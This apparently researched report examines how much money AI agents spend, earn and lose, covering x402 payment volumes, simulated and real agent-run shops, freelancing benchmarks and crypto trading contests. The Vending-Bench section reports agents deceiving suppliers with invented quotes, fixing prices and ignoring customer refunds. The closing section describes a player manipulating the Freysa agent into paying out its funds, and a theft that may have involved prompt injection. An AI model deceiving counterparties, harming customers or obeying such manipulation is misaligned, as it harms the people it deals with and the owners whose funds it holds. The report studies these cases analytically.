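Coinbase began charging its settlement fee on January 1, 2026, and daily settlements fell sharply the same day. The fee may have discouraged people from inflating the counts, but some of the largest groups of wallets also shut down that month, so Ling and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. From January to June, Base averaged about 145,500 settlements a day, compared with more than 2 million in November.

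Chainalysis sees signs of more serious use since then. It looked at wallets that had paid on at least two days, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. Of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. The median time between a wallet's first funding and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*.

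These changes suggest that someone set up the wallets for a purpose, but the purpose may not have been to buy anything. An operator who wants to inflate a count also funds wallets shortly before using them and refills them when they run out. The wallets that kept returning were often the ones least likely to belong to real customers. In Ling and colleagues' data, only about 2% of payers in the fictitious and internal classes were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers.

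### How much looks like the work of agents?

A payment between strangers may still come from a script, so Ling and colleagues' range is not an estimate of agents' spending. Hodge tried to estimate this spending from x402 payments on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. Known facilitators had settled 198.9 million payments there since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total.

Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million of likely commerce. Two tests then separated possible agents from ordinary automation:

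- The permissive test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount.
- The strict test also required the payer to keep this up for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller.

Agents accounted for 0.6% of the likely commerce under the strict test and 7.5% under the permissive test. That is about $154,000 to $1.9 million over roughly 16 months, or 0.3% to 3.6% of all the money settled.

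Hodge also estimates that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. Spread evenly over the 16 months, the $154,000 comes to about $9,600 a month and the $1.9 million to about $120,000. The monthly estimate therefore seems to be based on the strict test, and agents may have spent more.

Hodge argues that even the permissive test may undercount agents, because it treats varying prices as a sign that the payer is exploring different services. Many agents may do one job and buy from one service at a fixed price, and the test would class them as scripts.

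The dollar limit may matter even more. In the June 2026 analysis that Crowdfund Insider summarises, Chainalysis found that payments of $1 or more accounted for 95% of the value moved through x402 on Base. By looking only for small spenders, Hodge ruled out most of that money. An agent that regularly bought $30 datasets would fail both of Hodge's tests, even if a model had clearly chosen each one. Conversely, a simple script that buys from two sellers at varying prices could pass both tests.

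Hodge's $154,000 is close to Ling and colleagues' lower figure of $187,861, but the two don't confirm each other, because Hodge selected payers that behaved somewhat like agents, while Ling and colleagues selected sellers that appeared in a catalogue.

### Why the published totals disagree

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from which blockchains, dates and payments they include. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days. The protocol's own website, x402.org, reported $24 million, the data company Allium found about $3 million, and an analyst at Artemis, another data company, found $1.6 million after removing wallets that traded with themselves or passed money in circles. Levine's preference for the lowest figure is more persuasive because Levine is an investor at a16z crypto, a venture capital firm with a stake in the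 industry's growth.

The transaction count on x402.org is hard to reconcile with the blockchain records. In June 2026, Particle News' *coinbases x402 tops 100 million transactions on base* reported that the website showed 72.41 million transactions and $24.24 million for the latest 30 days. At the average rate Ling and colleagues measured for the first half of the year, Base would have had about 4.4 million transactions in 30 days. Other blockchains could account for some of the gap, but the website's count looks closer to the peak of late 2025, so it may have been out of date.

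Research that Visa commissioned from Artemis covers a longer period, from May 2025 to April 21, 2026. After removing payments it identified as tests or fake trading, Artemis counted 109.6 million x402 transactions worth $15.0 million, an average of about 14 cents each. That dollar total is close to what Ling and colleagues left unattributed, but Artemis kept about five times as many transactions. It evidently removed fewer of the tiny payments within linked groups, which add millions of transactions but little money.

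The highest total comes from *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the data company Bitquery. It covers every signed USDC authorisation on five blockchains in August 2026, including those unrelated to x402. Exchanges, shops and other businesses use the same kind of authorisation. About 88% of the money went through one contract on the Arbitrum blockchain. People use this contract to move USDC between blockchains, and without it the total was $317 million.

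| Source | Blockchains and period | What it includes | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, reported by Grigera Naón | Base, May 2025 to September 2026 | x402 payments | 138 million | Not part of this count |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | Authorised payments sent by 30 facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | Payments through known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
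| Artemis, for Visa | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to April 2026 | x402 payments, minus identified tests and fake trading | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | All signed USDC authorisations | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Totals for x402 agree fairly well when they cover a similar scope. Ling and colleagues also counted 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million on Solana, using a looser rule because Solana doesn't mark authorised payments in the same way. Together with the payments on Base, that makes about 186 million payments worth $53 million, close to Hodge's figures. The larger disputes are over which payments represent trade and which of those came from agents.

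Bitquery's recent count of agent payments can still mislead. It classed payments mainly by size, which doesn't show that a model made any of the decisions. Two patterns made up 83% of what it classed as agent payments. On Base, one wallet sent 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days from mid-July, averaging about 0.7 cents each. On Polygon, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent circulated among a few hundred payers and a few dozen recipients, totaling about $57,000.

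The remainder was about 2.2 million payments a month, spread among thousands of buyers and sellers. Some of the sellers are regular businesses. Fewer than 6% of the sellers on Base who received a payment in July received another in August, but 97% of the 95 sellers with at least 1,000 payments in July were still trading in August. The median seller took in $2.50 that month.

Solana may have a broader market, but the evidence conflicts. On one day in August, Bitquery counted more than 800,000 payments of a cent or less on Solana, and no seller received more than 5.4% of them. Ling and colleagues found that one recipient had received 64.5% of Solana's x402 payments, but they studied an earlier period and included only known facilitators. Bitquery's method doesn't depend on a list of facilitators, but it also counts spam and other tiny transfers.

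*x402-Zahlungen* (Adrian, 2026) reported nearly 12 million x402 payments on the XRP Ledger by October 3, 2026, citing a dashboard run by the infrastructure company t54. An executive at RippleX, which develops software for that blockchain, said most were purchases of data and AI model use. Ling and colleagues had linked t54 to one of the largest internal groups on Base, in which less than 1% of 29.5 million payments reached an outside party. t54's own count can't rule out that the XRP Ledger payments are also internal, though the Base finding doesn't show that they are.

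### What the buyers pay for

Most of the services on offer are things that software needs while it works. Levine lists Firecrawl, which charges one cent to extract the contents of a web page, Browserbase, which rents out browsers that a program can control, and Freepik, which generates images. StableEnrich combines business contacts and other data from several providers. Sales teams' agents use it to find potential customers, and each request costs a few cents.

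These companies also accept cards, so x402 is mainly a way to try a service once without opening an account or subscribing. Levine bought the article's payment data this way for $0.47.

Chainalysis also found purchases of financial analysis, code audits and answers from AI models. wallstreetONLINE reported that American wallets made 88.1% of the AI-model payments whose location Chainalysis could determine, and that Chinese wallets led in payments for security checks and code analysis. More than 87% of all payments Chainalysis counted were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents.

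The money has gone to fewer kinds of services than this list suggests. Among the sellers on Base that Hodge could identify, token speculation dominated in late 2025, alongside a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went to a single payment contract. AI services' share rose again in the middle of the year, mostly through one intermediary that passes on agents' payments. A few large customers or a new token can therefore change what the whole market appears to be for within months.

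### What the counts leave out

All these totals come from public blockchains, so they exclude agents that pay by card. In its article, Visa expects cards to suit consumer-sized purchases, such as flights and subscriptions, and stablecoins to suit payments of well under a dollar between programs. Circle gave Chainalysis a similar account, according to BTC-ECHO, though both companies have commercial reasons to favour this division. If they are right, outside researchers cannot see most of agents' largest everyday purchases, such as a $500 flight, which costs as much as 50,000 one-cent queries.

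The same gap affects MPP, since its users can also pay by card. Visa reports that MPP settled about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, starting in mid-March 2026. Dune's *Agentic Payments*, the documentation for a widely available dataset, states that the dataset includes only the protocol's blockchain payments. A researcher who used it to measure all agents' spending would miss every card purchase.

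Agents with wallets can also move money without any payment protocol. They can trade coins, lend them out or send them straight to another address, and none of this appears in an x402 count. The agent Lobstar Wilde, for example, mistakenly sent $450,000 in tokens by ordinary transfer, almost three times the total that Hodge attributed to agents across x402 under the strict test. To include such transfers, researchers would need to know which wallets agents control, but registration is voluntary and Hodge found that most participants don't declare their wallets.

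## Can agents earn money by selling goods or work?

Payment records show some of what agents spend but very little of what they earn. To study earning, researchers have mostly given an agent a small business and tracked its balance. In simulation, the best model tested by mid-2026 turned $500 into about $11,000 in a year. Agents have also run real shops, and one went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks. But people stocked that shop's shelves, made its purchases and got it out of bad deals, so the agent did not earn money on its own.

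### A simulated vending machine

The best-known test is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), built by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. *Vending-Bench* gave a model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent searched for products, emailed wholesalers, ordered stock and set prices. A sub-agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, enough for one model to reach day 222, and ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row.

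A second model, GPT-4o, wrote the wholesalers' replies. It also estimated each product's normal price, its normal daily sales and how strongly buyers react to price changes. Suppose a drink sells ten a day at $2, and each 1% increase in price cuts sales by 1.5%. At $2.40, a 20% increase, the machine would sell seven a day. The simulation then adjusted this sales figure for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products in the machine.

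The score was net worth, which counted unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that first round in early 2025, averaged $2,218 over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours, with no preparation, reached $844. But much of the models' net worth was unsold stock. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one finished with more than the original $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

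Every model also had runs that collapsed, usually after a small mistake about time. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a wholesaler's email, the agent assumed the goods had come, although they might not arrive until later that day. The sub-agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. In one such run, Sonnet declared the business closed, treated the next $2 fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a wholesaler of failing to deliver goods that had arrived and demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

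Backlund and Petersson checked whether these breakdowns happened because the model's memory filled up. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit, and across models there was almost no correlation between when the memory filled and when sales stopped. Money pressure didn't cause the breakdowns either. When the researchers removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, it sold no more than before and often waited for the next day.

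### Higher scores and worse conduct

These results come from an older version of the test and can't be compared with scores from Vending-Bench 2. The new version runs for a full simulated year and counts only the money in the bank at the end. According to Epoch AI's description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds.

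Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average final balance of $11,181.87 over five runs, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. It started with $500, so its profit was about $10,700. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could bring in roughly $63,000, nearly six times as much. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than having a person play through the year.

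A version called Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in the same location, each with its own machine, and lets them email, trade with and pay one another. Competition evidently makes the business harder. In a July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

Some of the money came from conduct that would get a real business into trouble. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also agreed to fix prices and then broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Over six Arena runs, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

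Opus 5 was right about the penalty in the simulation. The agents could complain to the management, but they only got an automatic reply. Outside the simulation, customers who paid by card could reverse the charge, and price-fixing can be a crime. So part of Opus 5's score probably measures how profitable a vending business is when misconduct has no consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, which suggests an agent can treat customers better and remain competitive.

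Results from other models also don't show that cheating reliably increases earnings. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 mostly avoided the deception its predecessors had used and earned less than they had. The next month's model, Claude Fable 5, lied to suppliers again, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported price-fixing cartels in 9 of the model's 12 runs in the company's other business simulations. But Fable 5 also underperformed, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence.

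Other researchers have since built simulations of larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes another vending test, lists benchmarks for online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. In all of these, a decision about stock affects cash long afterwards, a delayed effect that most tests of shopping agents don't include.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods. They put an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office: a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as its wholesaler.

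Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. The shop's value fell most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees wanted cubes too, and Claudius bought many and priced them below cost because it had quoted prices without doing any research.

Claudius also kept making smaller losses. Customers talked it into discount codes and sometimes into giving things away. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an easy profit. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online,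 Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had access to what it had paid for each item, a database for tracking customers and orders, and a web browser for comparing prices. It could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare as the phase went on.

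Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund on a $20 item costs a shop $20, while a 10% discount costs it $2. The manager turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

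The manager's messages were mostly about revenue. In one, it praised a day's takings of $408.75 and set a quarterly target of $15,000. The shop had reached $2,649.20, and the manager gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. On some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager shared many of the other agent's blind spots.

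Anthropic gives more credit to a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. The quoted prices rose and the waits grew longer, but both were realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing and other branded goods also helped, and many of its products sold at a profit. Even some tungsten cubes made money, and doing so became much easier after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them. The effect of each change can't be isolated, because the model, tools and instructions all changed, and employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals.

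The agents still needed people to approve purchases and point out legal problems, as well as to carry boxes. Claudius was given no way to pay suppliers so that it would have to check with a human before each purchase. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

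Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested a similar setup in their newsroom and tried to get free things from it. The business started with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism. An agent that can profit from cooperative customers may therefore still go broke when customers try to exploit it, as some will in any real shop.

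### Shops with a lease and employees

Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent sold store credit at its happy-hour discount, which amounted to borrowing from customers on terrible terms.

It later opened larger businesses anyway. Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 under an agent named Luna. The owners supplied $100,000 and a three-year lease and told Luna to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chooses the products and prices, deals with vendors and hires the staff. Human attendants were greeting customers and restocking the shelves when Axios visited for *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

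Luna soon made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including one for candles, judging by the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that was unlikely. Early press reports put total sales at about $2,000. At San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour, that would pay for roughly 100 hours of staff time, with nothing left for rent or stock.

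An agent named Mona also runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $5,000, and a loss on a publicity event Mona hosted. We can't tell from sales alone whether the café earns enough to cover wages and ingredients.

Andon's agents have been more impressive at hiring than at selling. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). An agent with money can therefore pay people to do some of the physical work it cannot do. People decided to open the shops, funded them and built in protections for the workers. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers, which may be a fair description of daily operations but not of how they were set up. ZenML's *Real-World AI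 Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists poor long-term planning and vulnerability to manipulation among the problems seen in Andon's real deployments.

### Paid remote work

Agents could also try to earn money by freelancing, which requires no shelves or stock. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects from experienced freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project included the client's brief, the files needed to start and the freelancer's finished work. The freelancers' work had cost a median of $200 per project and more than $140,000 in total.

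Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. Agents often handed in incomplete work or damaged files. They did better on some audio, image and writing jobs.

That score is more than a year old, and models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The design is still useful because it measures whether a whole job meets a paying client's standard. An agent that succeeds at one project in 40 can't make a business of it, even if each attempt is cheap, because clients would stop hiring it after a few failures.

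The agents would not have earned money even with a higher score, because no client paid for their work. The researchers also supplied the briefs, whereas a freelancer must find clients, agree on a price, handle revisions and collect the money, usually through a platform account tied to their identity.

### Bargaining for other people

Agents have done better at agreeing on prices. In a 2026 experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude agents trade employees' belongings on a Slack channel. The software picked agents at random, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once the market opened, no agent consulted its owner, even during a bidding war. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and told participants that goods would really change hands in only one of them.

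VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and offered more than 500 items. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, an average of about $22 each. None of that total is profit in the usual sense, because the employees already owned the goods and the money only moved from one employee to another.

Participants did better when their agent used a stronger model. Opus, the larger of the two Claude models used, sold items for $2.68 more per item than Haiku did and bought them for $2.45 less. On a $22 item, either difference is more than a tenth of the price. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. Participants with the weaker model didn't clearly notice that they were worse off, so they would have had little reason to complain or switch.

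These were colleagues trading small items in good faith, and they handed over the goods themselves. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study less friendly conditions. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), some agents act for invented customers and others for invented businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks questions, sometimes negotiates, and pays. The researchers know what each customer wanted and what every business offered, so they can calculate how close the result came to the best possible one.

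The best models of the time came close, but only when the search tool had already found the right businesses. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal that looked acceptable, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. If newer models still do this, a selling agent could earn more by answering quickly than by improving what it sells. Its income would then depend on a flaw that the developers of the buyers' agents have every reason to fix.

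### Which human help could an agent do without?

The amount of money involved varies less than the amount of help.

| Experiment | Sales | Profit or loss | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, Opus 5 | Simulated | About $10,700 a year, simulated | $500, the tools and a simulated market |
| Project Vend, first phase | Snacks, drinks and metal cubes | Loss | Premises, restocking, wholesale supply |
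| Project Vend, second phase | The same, plus branded goods | Few losing weeks by the end | The same, plus approval of purchases and rescue from bad deals |
| Andon Market | About $2,000 in early reports | Founders doubted a quick profit | $100,000, a lease, shop staff |
| Stockholm café | 44,000 kronor | Loss on one event; overall result unclear | Premises, baristas |
| Remote Labor Index | None; prices came from past jobs | None | Briefs, files and judges |
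| Project Deal | Just over $4,000 | None for the group as a whole | The goods, the money and the handover |

A profitable agent could pay for some of this help, such as shelf-stacking, which Luna already pays for with its owners' money. It would need starting capital only once if the business survives, and the business in Vending-Bench started with just $500. Leases and employment contracts are harder because software can't legally be a party to them.

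The cost of having people correct the agents' mistakes is the most important one and the hardest to measure. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports how many hours people spent doing this in Project Vend. If an employee paid $50 an hour spent four hours a week on it, the business would need $200 in weekly profit to cover that time. A small office shop could make a profit on its snacks and still lose money after paying for supervision.

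Agents that sell data or software to other programs could do without shelves, a lease and most conversations with customers. They would still need buyers, and most sellers in the x402 catalogue have earned almost nothing.

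## Can agents hold and manage cryptocurrency without losing it?

An agent that holds cryptocurrency can try to make money without customers, by trading coins or keeping ones that rise in price. It can also lose everything in a single irreversible transfer. In the largest published trial with real money, in early 2026, about one agent in six made a profit. A few agents had already become famous for their wealth, but most of that wealth came from gifts and publicity.

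### Early agents with famous tokens

Truth Terminal, also called Terminal of Truths, is a language model that the researcher Andy Ayrey connected to an account on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address that the account had posted. That October, somebody created the joke cryptocurrency GOAT in response to its posts, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reported a rally of more than $225 million within days of the agent endorsing GOAT.

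The model could write posts but could not trade or create tokens. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes a post in which Ayrey said that he managed the wallet and would not change its holdings until he had set up a way to govern them. He also disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT tokens, all gifts, and said he had not traded any. In International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, he said he filtered the model's posts for prejudice and dangerous information before publishing them.

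Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* estimated that Ayrey's wallet and Truth Terminal's together held about 0.3% of all GOAT. That share was worth about $675,000 on paper, with GOAT's total value at $225 million.

AIXBT, launched in late 2024, publishes commentary on cryptocurrency markets. People who hold its token can use its analysis service, so the token has a use besides speculation. The agent could send ether from a wallet that its operators used to build model portfolios. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported that the operators controlled the servers and the keys, and moved both after a theft in March 2025.

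### Six models with $10,000 each

Nof1, a company that studies AI in financial markets, gave models much more control. In its Alpha Arena contest in October 2025, six leading models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on the Hyperliquid exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* states that no human intervened. The models had numerical market data but no news.

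Hyperliquid offers perpetual futures, contracts that let traders bet on the price of a coin without owning it. Traders can bet that the price will fall, and they can use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money they put up. With five times leverage, a trader who bets on a rise earns 50% if the price goes up 10%, but loses the whole stake if it falls about 20%.

The contest lasted just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the results:

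| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Together the models lost $16,829, or 28% of their money. Only 25% to 30% of their trades made a profit. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, about three-quarters of its final profit, and Gemini paid $1,331 over 238 trades. Nof1 said that in early runs the models traded too often and took small gains that the fees erased.

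The ranking depended heavily on when the contest stopped. On October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. About a week later, Qwen was up 22% overall and DeepSeek 5%.

A second contest, season 1.5, ran for two weeks and ended in December 2025. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Grok 4.2 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four of the season's competitions. GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third, although ChatGPT and Gemini had finished at the bottom in the first season. The newer models may have been better traders, but luck could also have changed the order.

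### Why two weeks cannot show skill

Suppose six traders have no skill, and a typical day moves each one's balance up or down by 5%, which is easy to reach with leverage. Random daily moves partly cancel out, so the typical total gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching 5% × √16, or 20%, after 16 days. On average, the best of the six will gain about 1.27 times that, or about 25% before fees, which is slightly more than the 22% Qwen won with.

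Detecting even a very good trader this way would take years. A trader with a true average gain of 0.25% a day would nearly double the original stake in a year, even without reinvesting. But over 16 days, the expected gain is only 4%, which the 20% swings would hide. The expected gain would take 1,600 days, or more than four years, to reach twice the size of the typical random swing.

Researchers have since tried agents in other markets. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Rashid and Hong, 2026) describes an agent built for a live test on Tesla shares and bitcoin. *Testing AI in the Real World* (HKU Business School, 2026) announced a study of models as independent foreign-exchange traders. Live results are hard to compare across models released at different times, because a later model cannot trade live on the same days.

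In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models a total of 91 times on replays of three periods in the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. In the 2026 period, the best and worst models finished 8.7 percentage points apart, but two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed finished 5.2 points apart on average.

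A replay can overstate an agent's returns if the agent sees news from the future. Many earlier tests matched news to prices by date, so an agent trading at the 4 p.m. close could use a headline from 4:05. Wang tested a simple rule of buying shares after good company news and betting against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline became available only after its publication time.

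Models may also have memorized how past prices moved. Without any market data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly named the direction of 75% of the 2022 stock moves Wang asked about, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Wang therefore ran each period both with the real company names and dates and with them disguised.

The main analysis separated gains due to skill from gains due to a rising market. If the market gains 10%, a portfolio with 80% in ordinary shares and the rest in cash should gain about 8% without any skill in choosing them. If the portfolio gains 9% instead, the extra point is called alpha and might reflect skill. Wang also adjusted for a portfolio's tilt towards small companies, fast-growing companies or recent winners. None of the 91 runs had an alpha large enough to rule out chance, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the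 agents.

These were stocks, and the models were small to mid-sized, so the strongest models might do better at trading cryptocurrency, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest a large advantage. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues gave leading models 416 situations recorded from cryptocurrency trading and found no statistically clear difference in the quality of their decisions (*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, 2026).

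### Thousands of agents in decentralised finance

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of trading, lending and other services that run on smart contracts. Barton and colleagues studied DX Terminal Pro, a DeFi trading contest that ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. They work for the laboratory that built it, but the results they report are mostly unflattering.

People deposited 4,984 ether into 3,505 vaults, each managed by an agent. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and traded 12 joke coins on the Base blockchain. Owners used five sliders to set how often their agent traded, how much risk it took, the size of its trades, how long it held coins and how widely it spread its money. They could also write a strategy in ordinary language. About every five minutes, the model chose whether to buy, sell or wait, within the limits set by the sliders.

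Only 16.2% of the vaults finished with a profit, and the median vault ended with about 49% of its starting value. Owners still withdrew 92% of all the ether deposited, so either the larger vaults lost much less than the typical one, or their owners withdrew money before the agents had traded much of it.

The contest periodically eliminated the weakest coin and charged 2.3% on every trade. An agent that traded its whole balance 30 times would lose about half of it to fees even if prices never moved (0.977<sup>30</sup> is about 0.5). People might have lost money under these rules too.

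The agents also tended to make the same trades at the same time. For example, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought one coin, FEET, within an hour on March 1. Of the 908 vaults that bought it on its launch day, 82 still held it when the researchers checked, with an average loss of 20%. Using one model for every vault probably contributed to the rush, though the agents also saw much of the same market information.

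The laboratory's next system, DXAP, let users create agents to trade on Hyperliquid. Most of the agents traded simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices. In one week in August 2026, 15% of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. But the simulation left out some trading costs, so the agents would probably have done worse with real money.

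Much of the danger came from settings that people chose before trading began. The risk slider strongly influenced leverage, and median leverage was five times in both calm and turbulent markets. When losses use up too much of the money behind a leveraged position, the exchange closes it, which is called liquidation. Only 205 of 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents told to follow price trends and trade as often as possible held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations.

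The developers told agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, but this didn't help. Agents that stated the figure took positions of the same size as those that didn't, and were liquidated more often (in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2%). Barton and colleagues suggest that agents stated the figure mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, but almost half of those still closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing each position at a preset gain or loss would have improved the result by an average of 0.39 percentage points.

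Written instructions can still work if they specify the action. In Wang's tests, a rule to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain reduced the share of one agent's portfolio held in stocks by 30 percentage points and the portfolio's largest fall in value by 9 points. Models therefore seem better at following an investment rule than at finding profitable trades themselves.

Reliable totals for agents in DeFi are scarce. DX Terminal Pro recorded about $20 million in trades. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, repeats an unaudited claim that agents on the Virtuals platform, where AIXBT runs, paid one another more than $3 million without escrow to hold the money until delivery.

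### Losses from persuasion, theft and error

Freysa, a contest launched in November 2024, invited players to talk an agent into giving away its money, which it had been instructed never to do. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, with 70% of the fees going into the prize, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. The contest drew 482 attempts from 195 players. The last one convinced the model that its function for paying out money was for accepting donations, then offered to donate $100.

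The winner received 13.19 ether, which The Block valued at $47,316. Ether is easy to sell, so the winner could have sold it for close to that amount. The winner persuaded the model, but this wasn't theft, because the organisers had offered the money as a prize. Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect the agent's instructions and code, which makes the contest more informative than one with hidden rules.

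An agent that replies on social media would still be unsafe if it refused as reliably as Freysa, which turned down 481 attempts. Suppose an attacker can send it 1,000 messages for free, and each has a 1 in 482 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (481/482)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 87%. This assumes the attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from each failure.

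The cause of the AIXBT theft is less certain. In March 2025 the agent sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker after two malicious messages. That could have been prompt injection, but the operator said someone had broken into the agent's control dashboard and nobody had manipulated the model. When The Block reported the loss as either a scam or an exploit, the operator had not published a detailed technical account. Because the stolen coins were ether, the attacker could probably have sold them for close to the reported value.

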